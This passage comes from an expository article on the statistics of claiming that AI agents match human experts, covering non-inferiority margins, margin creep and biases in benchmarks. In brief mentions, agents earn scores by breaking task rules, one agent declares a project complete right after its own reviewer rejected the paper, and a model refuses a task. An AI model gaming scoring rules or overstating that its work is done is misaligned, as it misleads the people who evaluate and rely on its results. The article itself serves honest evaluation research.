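Unlike these tests, Bayesian statistics gives the probability that the AI matches the experts. It starts with a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each possible gap was before the study, and combines it with the data to produce a posterior, which describes how plausible each gap is afterwards.

The range from −δ to δ then becomes a region of practical equivalence, which Lakens lists among the alternatives to TOST. The probability that the AI and the experts are equivalent is the posterior probability that D lies inside this region. The probability that the AI is non-inferior is the posterior probability that D is above −δ.

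A flat prior treats all gaps as equally plausible in advance. In the 25-task example, the posterior is then a bell curve centred on the measured gap of −3, with a standard deviation of 4. It gives a 67% probability that the gap is within 5 points of zero, a 31% probability that the AI is worse by more than 5 points, and a 2% probability that it is better by more than 5 points. The 31% equals the p-value of the non-inferiority test. They match in this simple case because the prior is flat, and they can differ widely with any other prior.

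The table shows how much the prior matters. One reader has seen earlier models trail experts by about 10 points and expects a similar gap this time. Another expects the AI to perform roughly as well as the experts.

| Prior for the gap | Probability of equivalence before the study | After the study |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Not defined | 67% |
| Centred on −10, standard deviation 5 | 16% | 41% |
| Centred on 0, standard deviation 3 | 90% | 94% |

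The last reader ends up with a 94% probability that the AI is equivalent to the experts, but had already put it at 90% before the study. A Bayesian claim of parity should therefore be reported with its prior, and preferably with the results under a more sceptical one. Lakens suggests reporting Bayesian and ordinary tests side by side, because Bayesian tests describe what it is reasonable to believe, while ordinary tests limit how often researchers reach false conclusions. More data reduces the disagreement between readers. With 400 tasks and the same measured gap of −3, all three priors give a probability of equivalence between 96% and 99%.

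## Choosing the margin

With a wide enough margin, almost any result counts as a match. In the ten-against-ten example, the data could not rule out a shortfall of 0.29, so the AI would fail a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.15 and pass one with a margin of 0.30. Because the margin affects the result so much, whoever picks it should be able to explain why a shortfall of that size would not matter.

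Drug regulators have the most developed method for choosing a margin. They base the margin on the benefit of the existing drug. A new drug may be less effective, as long as it keeps part of that benefit.

### The fixed-margin method

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends a procedure called the fixed-margin method. As Schumi and Wittes describe it, it has four steps:

1. Collect earlier trials that compared the existing drug with a placebo, and combine them into one estimate of the drug's effect, with a 95% confidence interval.
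2. Take the end of that interval nearest to zero. This cautious estimate of the drug's whole effect is M1.
3. Decide what fraction of M1 the new drug has to keep. The part it may lose is M2, which becomes the margin.
4. Run the new trial, and conclude that the new drug is non-inferior if the 95% interval for the difference lies wholly above −M2.

In a research comparison, novices can take the place of the placebo. Suppose that earlier studies scored attempts from 0 to 1 and found that experts beat novices by 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.56. M1 is then 0.24, the lower end of the interval, and if the AI has to keep half of it, the margin is 0.12. An AI that passes trails the experts by less than 0.12, and since the experts lead the novices by at least 0.24, the AI must lead the novices by more than 0.12. This margin therefore guards against the case where the AI and the experts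 score alike only because neither did much better than novices.

If the margin is all of M1, passing the test would show only that the AI is better than a novice. The FDA allows a margin this wide for drugs in some settings, although a drug that passes may have too small an effect to help patients.

The convention that a new treatment must keep half of the existing treatment's effect can be far too lenient. Schumi and Wittes give the example of an injected childhood vaccine that prevents 96% of cases. An oral vaccine that prevented 48% would keep half the effect and clearly beat a placebo, but few parents would choose it to spare a child an injection. In *Study Design Considerations for the Evaluation of Pancreatic Enzyme Replacement Therapy*, Konstan, Ramsey and colleagues (2026) call the 50% rule a starting point for discussion and say that a very effective existing treatment may require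 a tighter margin. By the same reasoning, if experts nearly always find a dangerous flaw in a safety test and novices nearly always miss it, an AI that finds it half the time can't replace the experts.

Few drug trials use the fixed-margin method. Althunian, de Boer and colleagues (2017), in *Methods of defining the non-inferiority margin in randomized, double-blind controlled trials*, reviewed 273 trials published up to early 2015. The trial reports did not explain the choice of 158 margins. Researchers derived 47 from the existing drug's record, but only 13 of these from the cautious end of the interval. Most of the others came from the central estimate, which in the example above would give a margin of 0.20 (half of 0.40) instead of 0.12. Expert opinion was the basis for 42 margins, nine repeated a margin from a similar trial, and five came from earlier results of the new drug. Among trials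 that stated what fraction of the existing drug's effect the new one had to keep, the fraction ranged from 0 to 85%.

### The synthesis method

The synthesis method also uses the earlier placebo trials, but without turning them into a fixed margin. Researchers decide what fraction, f, of the existing drug's effect the new one has to keep, and then test that claim directly with the old and new data together. In the research version, E is the experts' estimated lead over novices. The AI's own lead over novices is D + E, so it keeps more than the fraction f if D + (1 − f)E is above zero. The test statistic is

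z = (measured gap + (1 − f)E) / √(SE² + (1 − f)²SE_E²)

where SE_E is the standard error of E.

The fixed-margin and synthesis methods can disagree. Suppose an AI trails the experts by 0.05, with a standard error of 0.05. The lower end of the 95% interval is about −0.15, so the AI fails the fixed-margin test with a margin of 0.12. In the synthesis test, E is 0.40 and its standard error is about 0.08. With f at one half, z is 0.15/0.065, or about 2.3, so the AI passes at the 2.5% level. The fixed-margin method is stricter because it uses the unfavorable end of a confidence interval twice, once for the old data and once for the new.

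Schumi and Wittes note that the synthesis method needs slightly fewer patients but is sensitive to its assumptions, above all the constancy assumption that the effect in the earlier studies still holds in the present one. It also leaves less room for clinical judgment about the acceptable loss. The fixed-margin method has another advantage for AI comparisons, because readers can see the margin before the study starts and object to it.

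### Why AI studies rarely have the data

Both methods need a good estimate of how far experts outperform novices on the same kind of task, with the same scoring and time limit. Medicine often has a comparable estimate, because companies commonly test a drug against a placebo before it reaches the market. But employers don't have to run trials to show that experienced researchers outperform beginners. A team that can afford only a few human attempts also tends to spend its money on experts, since its main comparison is between experts and the AI.

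Estimating M1 takes more than a few novices, because a small sample widens the interval and so lowers M1. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, it takes about 19 experts and 19 novices to get an interval from 0.24 to 0.56. With five of each and the same measured lead of 0.40, M1 falls to about 0.04 and the margin to 0.02. The next study would then need about 2,500 attempts each from the AI and the experts to have a reasonable chance of showing that an AI equal to the experts is non-inferior.

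Using the unmodified starter code as the baseline costs much less than using novices, but the baseline is lower. If experts beat the starter code by 0.60, with an interval from 0.50 to 0.70, half of the cautious estimate of 0.50 is 0.25. That is slightly more than M1 in the comparison with novices, so an AI could pass with that margin and be no better than a novice.

### Margins from differences between people

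If a study has no novice group, researchers can base the margin on how much experts differ from one another. This approach is common where AI systems label or interpret data.

Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues (2025), in *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing*, compared nine tests of this general kind for software that detects seizures in brain recordings of newborns. Since no objective record of the seizures exists, the tests measure how well the software agrees with human experts. The most reliable test starts with the agreement among the experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Researchers then draw many artificial data sets from the real one (a technique called bootstrapping) to see how much this figure varies. The margin is the distance from the figure's average to the value that cuts off its lowest 2.5%. The AI then replaces each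 expert in turn. It passes if the average drop in agreement is smaller than the margin in at least 95% of the artificial data sets.

In simulations with 30 raters, some accurate and some not, this test classified the raters with a weighted accuracy of 96% to 99%. Two other tests, which took their margins from the most extreme differences between pairs of human raters, reached only 66% to 69%. Passing every rater would have scored 66%, so those margins were so wide that the tests were almost useless.

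Kljajic and colleagues also tested a published seizure detector from 2019. When it replaced an expert, agreement could fall by as much as 0.176, well beyond the margin of 0.077, so the detector failed the non-inferiority test. An earlier study had found the same detector non-inferior by a different criterion.

Even in the successful test, the margin depends on the amount of data as well as on the experts, because it measures how precisely the study estimated the experts' agreement. Four times as many recordings would roughly halve the margin. A small study therefore allows a larger shortfall than a big one, although a missed seizure does the same harm in both.

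*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) bases the margin on the variation between groups of people. Two separate groups label the same items, and the margin is the difference between the groups' levels of internal agreement, multiplied by a fraction such as 0.5 or 0.8. The language model GPT-4o mini then replaces one member of a group at a time. It passed an equivalence test on film ratings (p = 0.004) but failed on judging the truth of political statements (p = 0.155).

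The failure is weak evidence about the model. On the political statements, the measured difference was negligible, with average agreement of 0.098 for humans only and 0.100 with the model included. But the margin was unstable, averaging 0.034 with a standard deviation of 0.030 over repeated trials. Agreement also depends little on any one member of a group of 43. Replacing a person with random labels lowered it only to 0.090, a drop well inside the average margin. The p-values are also hard to trust because the formula treats the number of bootstrap samples as the sample size, and researchers can increase that number without collecting new data.

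A more general weakness is that noisier experts make the test easier. Suppose researchers set the margin at half the standard deviation of the experts' scores. A group of similar, well-rested experts might have a standard deviation of 0.10, and so a margin of 0.05. A mixed group, with some members hurried or new to the field, might have a standard deviation of 0.30 and a margin of 0.15. An AI that is truly 0.10 behind would count as matching the mixed group but not the uniform one. With the fixed-margin method, more scatter among the experts makes the test harder, because it widens the interval for their lead over novices and so lowers M1.

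The argument for basing the margin on human variation is that nobody notices a gap much smaller than the usual difference between colleagues. If two experts picked at random typically differ by 0.20, an employer who hires one of them has little reason to object to an AI that is 0.02 worse. However, individual differences average out over a large team, while an AI system's shortfall remains because every copy has it. If a laboratory replaced a hundred researchers with copies of the same model, its average performance would fall by the full gap, however much the researchers had differed from one another.

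### Margins from cost and benefit

A margin can also reflect how much quality a user would give up for a cheaper or faster result. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) includes such a margin in its test of whether a language model can replace people who label data. The test needs at least three human annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items that they and the model have all labelled.

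1. Set one annotator aside and treat the labels of the others as the standard.
2. For each item, measure how well the model agrees with the others, and how well the excluded annotator does. With categories, this is the share of the others who chose the same label.
3. Compute the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the excluded annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the model. A tie counts for both.
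4. Test whether the model's share is above the annotator's share minus ε, a number that represents the savings from using the model.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The fourth step is a non-inferiority test with ε as the margin. Suppose ε is 0.2, the model does at least as well as the annotator on 70% of items, and the annotator does at least as well as the model on 80%. The gap is −0.10. With 100 items, its standard error is 0.07, so the gap is 1.4 standard errors above −0.20 and the model fails. With 200 items and the same percentages, the gap is 2.0 standard errors above −0.20 and the model would pass, at least before the correction for several annotators.

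Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for skilled workers such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. The value is larger for experts because they cost more, so replacing them saves more. They also recommend a smaller ε when the annotators often disagree, which partly offsets the advantage that this disagreement gives the model.

The choice of ε largely determines the result. Calderon and colleagues varied it for four language models from 2024 on ten data sets. Above 0.3, nearly all the models passed on nearly every data set; the exceptions were a set of summary ratings and one model's descriptions of puzzle shapes. Below 0.05, nearly all of them failed, except on restaurant star ratings. All three recommended values lie between these, where a modest change in ε can reverse the result. Even at 0.2, all the models failed on the same two of the three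 data sets labelled by experts.

This reasoning leads to the opposite advice from the vaccine example. Regulators tighten the margin when the existing treatment is very good, because patients have more to lose, whereas Calderon and colleagues widen it when the humans are experts, because replacing them saves more. Both approaches make sense for their purposes. A laboratory deciding whether to use a model can reasonably count the savings, but a model's price is not evidence of its skill, so a claim that an AI is as good as an expert should not rest on a margin that is wide only because the AI is cheap. If the developer means that the AI is good enough for the price, it can say so and report both performance and price.

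### Conventional effect sizes

When researchers have neither novices nor a cost calculation, they often use a conventional margin. Psychologists call a difference of 0.2 standard deviations small, and some AI studies use it as the margin. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (An, 2026) used it to test whether mathematics questions written by language models were as good as official questions from the SAT, an American university admission test. Two language models scored about 1,000 questions from each source on 24 criteria. The average scores were close, between 4.64 and 4.89 out of 5, but only 9 to 12 of the 24 criteria passed the equivalence test, depending on the judge and the method of analysis. The model-written questions were fluent and accurate, and the criteria that failed mostly concerned difficulty, depth and the quality of the wrong answers.

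An justifies a bound of 0.2 by arguing that 0.3 might pass questions that are not equivalent and that 0.1 would need impractically large samples. But the sample size a study needs has no bearing on how large a difference matters. A bound of 0.1 also may not require such large samples. If the bound refers to the standard deviation of the paired differences, a single comparison of about 1,000 matched questions would have roughly an 86% chance of passing at 0.1 when the true difference is zero.

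A margin in standard deviations also changes with the spread of the scores. A margin of 0.2 standard deviations is 0.05 points if expert scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, but only 0.02 points if their standard deviation is 0.10. The same program with the same fault could be acceptable in one study and unacceptable in another just because the experts' scores varied more in the first. Still, a conventional margin has the advantage that the researchers did not invent it to suit their own results.

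### What a margin means on a research score

An absolute margin is a fixed number of points, such as 0.12. A relative margin is a percentage of the experts' score, like the 20% margin that the MASAI trial applied to the rate of missed cancers. The difference matters most on hard tasks. If experts succeed 10% of the time, an AI that never succeeds could count as non-inferior under an absolute margin of just over 10 percentage points. A relative margin of 10% would require the AI to succeed more than 9% of the time, which is sensible but takes a very large sample to show. Schumi and Wittes calculate that a drug trial with this relative margin would need about 19,200 patients per group if the existing drug works 10% of the time, compared with 2,100 if it works half the time and 930 if it works 70% of the time.

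The table applies several rules to one hypothetical study. The experts average 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and score 0.40 higher than novices on average (interval 0.24 to 0.56). The last column shows roughly how many attempts each side needs for 80% power, assuming the AI is exactly as good as the experts and the test allows a 2.5% false positive rate.

| Rule | Margin | Attempts per side |
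|---|---|---|
| 0.2 standard deviations | 0.05 | 390 |
| 10% of the experts' average | 0.06 | 270 |
| Half of M1 (fixed-margin method) | 0.12 | 70 |
| Half of the central estimate of the experts' lead | 0.20 | 25 |
| All of M1 | 0.24 | 17 |

A researcher could defend any of these margins in a published paper, but the largest is almost five times the smallest, and testing against it takes less than a twentieth as much data.

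With research scores, the loss in performance that a margin allows can also depend on how researchers convert raw results to a common scale. Suppose a kernel task gives 0 to a program that takes 10 milliseconds and 1 to a program that takes 2, with a straight line between them. A drop from 1 to 0.88 means going from 2 to 2.96 milliseconds, which is 48% slower. A drop from 0.12 to 0 means going from 9.04 to 10 milliseconds, which is only 11% slower. If the researchers scored the logarithm of the time instead, a drop of 0.12 would mean about 21% slower anywhere on the scale.

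A margin on the average also permits very different patterns of failure. If the experts average 0.60 on every task, an AI can end up 0.12 behind by doing slightly worse on all of them, or by matching the experts on four-fifths of the tasks and scoring zero on the rest. An AI that fails the second way might be useless for unsupervised work, because its users would not know in advance which tasks it will fail. An's results show a milder version of this, with similar averages despite differences on half the criteria or more. A study can guard against this by setting a separate limit for each type of task, though each limit then needs enough data of its own.

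The units of a marking scheme can be easier to interpret, as with the margin of one rubric point in a comparison of AI agents with human reverse engineers, but someone still has to judge how much a point matters. Schumi and Wittes describe asking a panel of clinicians how much benefit they would give up for a treatment's other advantages, perhaps by thinking through 100 cases. Researchers could similarly show experienced colleagues pairs of finished results that differ by known amounts, without saying who produced them, and find how large the difference can be before the colleagues would no longer accept the weaker result in place of the stronger. The colleagues should do this before anyone knows the AI's score.

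### Fixing the margin before the data

Researchers can let any AI pass by choosing the margin after seeing the results, but they can also choose a self-serving margin in advance. Schumi and Wittes say that investigators sometimes calculate the largest trial their budget allows and then justify the margin that such a trial can handle. With 20 attempts per side and a standard deviation of 0.25, the margin that gives 80% power is about 0.22. That is nearly all of M1 in the example above, so an AI could pass with little more than a novice's skill. The European Medicines Agency warns against widening a margin because the proper one would need too many patients. A team that cannot run enough attempts to test a meaningful margin can still publish its estimate and interval, without claiming a match.

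A trial that narrowly misses its preset margin has still failed to show non-inferiority. Konstan and colleagues describe a trial in people with cystic fibrosis that compared liprotamase, an enzyme treatment not derived from pigs, with an existing pig-derived product. The trial measured how much dietary fat patients absorbed, with a margin of 15 percentage points. The lower end of the 95% interval was −16, so the trial did not show non-inferiority. A margin of 17 might have looked just as reasonable beforehand. But if researchers could move the margin by two points whenever they needed to, it would no longer limit how often an inferior treatment passes.

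Some studies have no good basis for a preset margin and calculate a bound from the data instead. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied what happens when an automated research pipeline switches to a newer version of the language model that scores its proposals. They tested, for example, whether the old and new versions agreed more when both received the same facts about a proposal. The effect was 0.060 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.039 to 0.158. They then calculated the smallest range symmetric around zero that contains the whole 90% interval. It was ±0.143, so the data rule out an effect of 0.143 standard deviations or more in either direction.

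Zhang and Yang call such figures exclusion bounds and say that they are not strict claims of equivalence, because nobody decided beforehand that 0.143 was too small to matter. Even an imprecise study has an exclusion bound. In another of their tests, with 40 proposals, the bound on a correlation was 0.412, so the test could not rule out a substantial relationship.

The corresponding figure for non-inferiority is the smallest margin that the AI would have passed, which can be read from the lower end of the confidence interval. If that end is −0.15, the AI would pass with any margin above 0.15. Studies should report this figure beside the preset margin and the verdict. For the AI that trailed by 0.05 with a standard error of 0.05, researchers would report that it did not meet the preset margin of 0.12 and that the smallest margin it would have met was about 0.15. Readers can then see that the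 data support a use that tolerates a shortfall of 0.20, but not one that tolerates only 0.05. The study still needs a preset margin for its own claim, because otherwise researchers could describe whatever bound they obtained as negligible.

### How repeated comparisons let quality drift down

Even a well-chosen margin can fail if the standard of comparison changes. Suppose drug A beats a placebo, drug B proves non-inferior to A, and drug C proves non-inferior to B. Each drug may be slightly worse than the one before, and with generous margins C could be no better than the placebo. Schumi and Wittes report that statisticians call this "biocreep" for drugs and "technocreep" for devices. They add that the problem is usually less serious, since a new drug can pass because it is as good as the old one.

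AI developers have a strong incentive to chain comparisons, testing each new model against the last accepted one, because rerunning that model costs far less than collecting new human attempts. Suppose experts average 0.60, novices average 0.20, and the margin is 0.12. If the first model scores 0.08 below the experts and each later model scores 0.08 below the one before it, every difference is within the margin, and each model would pass in a large enough study. The fifth model would score 0.20, the same as the novices.

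Leading models have mostly improved from one generation to the next, so a steady decline in the best systems is unlikely. The risk is greater when a company replaces a model with a smaller and cheaper version, or updates a component that nobody checks against people any more, such as an automated judge. When Zhang and Yang replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 as a judge, the new version gave the same score to 93% of 300 research proposals. Its ability to separate sound proposals from flawed ones fell from 0.73 to 0.24 standard deviations. A direct comparison would catch a change that large. But if a laboratory had already adopted version 3.2 and tested the next judge only against it, almost any judge would have looked good enough.

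The remedy is to compare each new model with the original human baseline, on the same tasks and with the same margin. If that is too expensive to do every time, developers can limit the total loss across the chain instead of allowing a new margin at each step. Adding up the smallest margin that each comparison would have passed gives a bound on that total. If three successive comparisons could rule out only shortfalls of more than 0.15, 0.10 and 0.12, the latest model could be as much as 0.37 below the experts, even if every model in the chain passed its own test.

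## Biases that make unequal performers look equal

A study with a well-chosen margin can still reach the wrong conclusion if it measures the gap badly. Suppose the margin is 0.12 and an AI truly scores 0.40 on tasks where experts score 0.60. Computers crash in half of all attempts, by the AI and the experts alike, and each crashed attempt gets the starter code's score of 0.20. The averages fall to 0.30 and 0.40, so the measured gap is −0.10 instead of −0.20. With enough attempts, the AI will pass the non-inferiority test, even though the study treated both groups the same.

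Such a study lacks assay sensitivity, the ability to reveal a real difference between better and worse performers. Sloppy conduct usually makes a superiority trial less likely to succeed. If many patients forget to take their pills, a good drug looks more like a placebo, and the company fails to show that it is better. In a non-inferiority trial, the same forgetfulness can produce a false success, because it makes a weak drug look more like a strong one. EMA calls this a crucial difference between the two kinds of trial. Under FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), non-inferiority counts as evidence that a drug works only if the trial could have told an effective treatment from a less effective one.

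Crashes, unsuitable tasks and grading mistakes shift the measured gap between the AI and the experts, so collecting more data only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value.

### Tasks that hide the difference

A scale with a ceiling cannot show how far ahead the best performers are. Suppose that without a ceiling, scores would average 1.10 for the experts and 0.90 for the AI, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. If the scale stops at 1.00, the averages fall to about 0.94 and 0.84, which halves the gap. A floor has the same effect when tasks are so hard that most attempts score zero.

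Easy tasks shrink the measured gap between the AI and the experts. If a novice can finish 15 of a study's 25 tasks, the AI will probably match the experts on those 15. A shortfall of 0.20 on the other ten then averages out to 0.08 over all 25.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) designed eight AI research tasks to avoid both problems. The tasks measure how well a person or model plans experiments and interprets the results, while the same AI programmer writes and runs the code for everyone. They chose tasks on which experts fall far short of the best achievable score but can far exceed a deliberately naive solution. They tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, mainly comparing how much computing time each model and the best expert needed to reach the same score. This measure rose from 0.03 for GPT-4 to 2.3 for Claude Opus 5.5, so the tasks can separate weak performers from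 strong ones.

An AI's training data may also have included a test task or its solution. Suppose an AI scores 0.40 on new tasks and 0.70 on tasks that were in its training data. If 40% of the test tasks were in that data, it averages 0.52, and its shortfall against experts who score 0.60 shrinks from 0.20 to 0.08. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote their tasks from scratch and have not released them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework, likewise recommends private tasks and an independent audit of both the tasks and the results.

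Score ceilings and easy tasks shrink the measured gap between the AI and the experts, whichever is ahead. Memorised solutions raise only the AI's score, so they can also make it look better than the experts when it is not.

### Experts who are not at their best

An AI can also appear to match experts because the experts did not try very hard. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared research ideas from 49 experts in language technology with ideas from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each expert had ten days to write up one idea for $300, with a $1,000 bonus for each of the five best. They spent 5.5 hours on average, and 37 of them thought of the idea on the spot. On average, the experts rated their idea in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on before.

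The agent generated 4,000 candidate ideas on each topic, about 200 of them distinct, and submitted the ones it ranked highest. The study therefore compared a typical idea from an expert with ideas the AI had selected from a large batch. This is a fair test of what each side produces under those conditions, but it doesn't show how the AI compares with experts who offer their best ideas.

A short time limit can also hide a gap between AI and experts. If experts would score 0.60 in two days but only 0.45 in four hours, an AI that scores 0.42 is 0.03 behind the four-hour experts and 0.18 behind the two-day ones. A claim of parity should therefore state how much time the experts had.

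Low effort can also make the AI look worse than it is, even when both sides have the same budget. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two long research projects in which the agents stopped after spending less than half of their budget for model use. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own automated reviewer had rejected the paper.

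### Grading errors

Many research tasks have a pass/fail grade, and graders make two kinds of mistake. A grader's sensitivity is the probability of passing a correct solution, and its specificity is the probability of failing an incorrect one. If a group truly succeeds on a share p of its attempts, its observed pass rate is

sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The first part counts correct solutions that pass, and the second counts incorrect ones that pass by mistake. Subtracting the experts' pass rate from the AI's leaves

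observed gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap

Grading with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8 multiplies the true gap in success rates by 0.7. If the experts truly succeed 60% of the time and the AI 46%, their observed pass rates are 62% and 52.2%. The true gap of −0.14 therefore appears as −0.098, which is within a margin of 0.10.

These errors also raise the test's false positive rate. Suppose the experts succeed 60% of the time and the AI 50%, a gap exactly equal to the margin. The AI should pass only 2.5% of the time if grading is perfect. This grader shrinks the expected gap from −0.10 to −0.07, so the AI passes about 14% of the time with 400 attempts per side and nearly half the time with 2,000.

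If researchers know the grader's error rates, they can correct the observed gap and its standard error by dividing both by the multiplier. This works only if the error rates are the same for AI and human solutions. If incorrect AI solutions look more convincing than incorrect human ones, and the grader's specificity for AI solutions is 0.7, the AI's pass rate rises to 57.6% and the observed gap shrinks to −0.044.

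An agent can also earn a score by breaking the task's rules, such as by training on data meant only for checking progress, and an automatic scorer that misses the violation will pass an invalid solution. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor examine every submission, confirmed its findings by hand and discarded the violations. The auditor found no violations in the final submissions of the four leading models they checked.

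### Best-of-k scores

If an AI makes several attempts and researchers report only the best, the reported score reflects luck as well as skill. The table shows how far, on average, the best of k equally skilled attempts lies above their mean if the scores follow a bell curve. The last column applies this to an AI that averages 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.10.

| Attempts (k) | Standard deviations above the mean | Expected best score |
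|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| 150 | 2.6 | 0.71 |

If experts average 0.60, an AI that averages 0.45 is 0.15 behind. Its best score in ten runs matches the expert average, and its best in 150 runs is well above it, even though the AI has not improved.

Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, report both the mean and the best run. They took five prize-winning or highlighted machine learning papers, removed the new method from each paper's code, and asked an agent based on GPT-5 to find a method that did as well or better. The agent made three runs per task. On a task about teaching a model new categories without losing old ones, its mean accuracy was 30.75%, with a standard deviation of 37.39 points, and its best run reached 80.4%. The published method reached 88.0%, so the agent's best run achieved 91% of the published result,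 while its mean was 35% of it.

Even the 91% is misleading. The agent's starting code included an older method with 86.75% accuracy, so the agent would have done better by submitting that method unchanged. Dividing by the published result hides this, because the older method then scores 99%. Jaffe and Sherburn avoid the problem by scoring the naive solution 0 and the best expert attempt 1.

On another task, explaining a model's time-series predictions, one of the agent's runs beat the published result, 0.589 to 0.463. The mean of its three runs was 0.329, and across all five tasks only one run in 15 improved on the methods it started with. GPT-5 is now well behind the leading models, but the gap between an agent's best and typical runs is a problem for newer models too.

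A best-of-k score can be appropriate when a laboratory can afford k runs and can tell which one succeeded. For a fair comparison, the agent or its user must choose the best run using information available at the time, such as results on practice data, not the final test scores. The cost of the AI must also include all k runs, and the experts should have a similar opportunity to try several approaches.

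Taking the best human attempt has the opposite effect. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight tasks, kept the best attempt on each task, and averaged six runs of each model. With about three experts per task, this raises the human baseline by roughly 0.85 standard deviations. Opus 5.5 still reached the same scores with less computing time, by a factor of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it outperformed the average expert on these tasks.

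Leaving out failed runs also inflates a score. An agent that averages 0.60 on valid outputs but fails three times in ten averages 0.42 when failures count as zero. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents for business users, averages three successful attempts by the model, while other benchmarks count an invalid submission as zero. In *TasteVal*, Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusal as missing data. They also compared everyone on the remaining seven tasks, where Opus 5.5's advantage was almost the same (2.25 instead of 2.30).

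### A published record as the comparator

Some benchmarks compare an AI with the best published result instead of with hired experts. *AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) did this for 20 machine learning tasks and called the published results "human SOTA" (state of the art). It tested 14 agents, each a model combined with a program that directs its work, and ran each agent at least ten times per task.

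The agents beat the record in at least one run on four of the 20 tasks. Each task had at least 140 runs, so that figure is close to a best-of-150 score. Only 1.58% of agent-task combinations beat the record.

A record is often the best of many research groups' attempts, which makes it hard to beat, but it can be easy to beat if few people have worked on the problem recently. One of the four records that the agents beat was 90.5% accuracy in judging whether one sentence follows from another, set by just fine-tuning a standard language model. The agent reached 93.1% by combining two models. Another record dated from 2020, and the agent beat it using a language model published later. An expert attempting these tasks today with the same tools might also have beaten the records.

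A record is also a single number, so it doesn't show how much experts vary, and nobody knows how many hours or failed attempts went into it. Researchers can test whether an AI's mean score is within a margin of the 90.5% record, but the result doesn't show whether the AI matches what experts would achieve with the same 24 hours and one graphics processor.

Setting the bottom of the scale at a very low score can also make an agent look closer to the record. Lupidi and colleagues set 0 at the worst score that any agent achieved and 1 at the record, after a transformation that gives more weight to improvements near a perfect score. On a task where the record is 90% accuracy, an agent with 80% accuracy scores 0.50 if the worst run had 60%, but 0.68 if the worst run had 10%. Adding one very bad agent to the study would therefore shrink the apparent shortfall from 0.50 to 0.32, even though the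 first agent's accuracy and the record stayed the same.

### When the experts change

Drug researchers who leave out the placebo group assume that the existing drug still works as well as it did in earlier trials, which is called the constancy assumption. AI researchers make the same kind of assumption whenever they reuse an old human baseline or take a margin from an earlier comparison of experts with novices.

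AI tools have made this assumption doubtful. Suppose experts without AI averaged 0.60 in an earlier study, and experts using current AI tools would average 0.70. With a margin of 0.12, an AI that averages 0.55 is within the margin of the earlier experts but not of present ones. The margin may also be out of date. If it was set at half of a cautious estimate of experts' lead over novices, and AI tools have since shrunk that lead by helping novices more, an AI within the margin may be no better than a novice with the same tools. EMA warns that a preset margin may no longer be appropriate if the existing treatment performs differently from what researchers assumed, and asks researchers to set a stricter margin if they expect such a change.

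Recent studies differ on whether the human experts could use AI. Jaffe and Sherburn did not let their experts use it to design experiments or interpret results. The human participants in *AppSci-Bench* could use the coding assistant Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that the agent used. A study that excludes AI tools tests whether the AI can do what a person does unaided. Allowing the tools comes closer to what an employer needs to know, because it tests whether the AI alone can replace a person as people now work.

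Letting people use the same model as the agent also tends to make the scores similar, because people may pass much of the work to the model. In *AppSci-Bench*, neither side was consistently ahead, although the agent trailed the better of two human attempts on most tasks. This gap is weaker evidence of human superiority than it appears. Even if the agent and both people were equally skilled and their scores followed the same bell curve, the agent's average over three attempts would trail the better person about 70% of the time.

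The AI side of a comparison also goes out of date, usually faster. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) argue in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date. A study that finds an AI inferior to experts is therefore weak evidence about that AI's successor.

### Proxy outcomes

A proxy outcome is an easily measured substitute for the outcome that matters. Reading a research proposal takes minutes and carrying it out takes months, so a study of research ideas is much faster if reviewers score only the proposals. But two performers who look equal on the proxy can differ on the real outcome, and one who looks better on the proxy can even do worse.

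In a 2024 Stanford study, 79 expert reviewers scored research proposals from experts and from Claude 3.5 Sonnet without knowing who had written them. An AI had first rewritten all the proposals in one style, and in a small check, experts could tell AI ideas from human ones only half the time. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas as significantly more novel, 5.64 against 4.84 on a scale of 1 to 10. The AI's overall score was also higher, 4.85 against 4.68, but that difference was not significant.

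For the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first study. They randomly assigned each researcher one idea, 19 from experts and 24 from the AI, without revealing its source. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on the project and wrote a short paper about it. A new group of 58 reviewers then scored the results. The table gives the average scores of these 43 ideas before and after the researchers carried them out.

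| Score (1–10) | Expert ideas, before | AI ideas, before | Expert ideas, after | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 5.78 | 4.90 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 5.65 | 4.48 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 6.00 | 4.78 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 5.38 | 3.97 | 3.41 |

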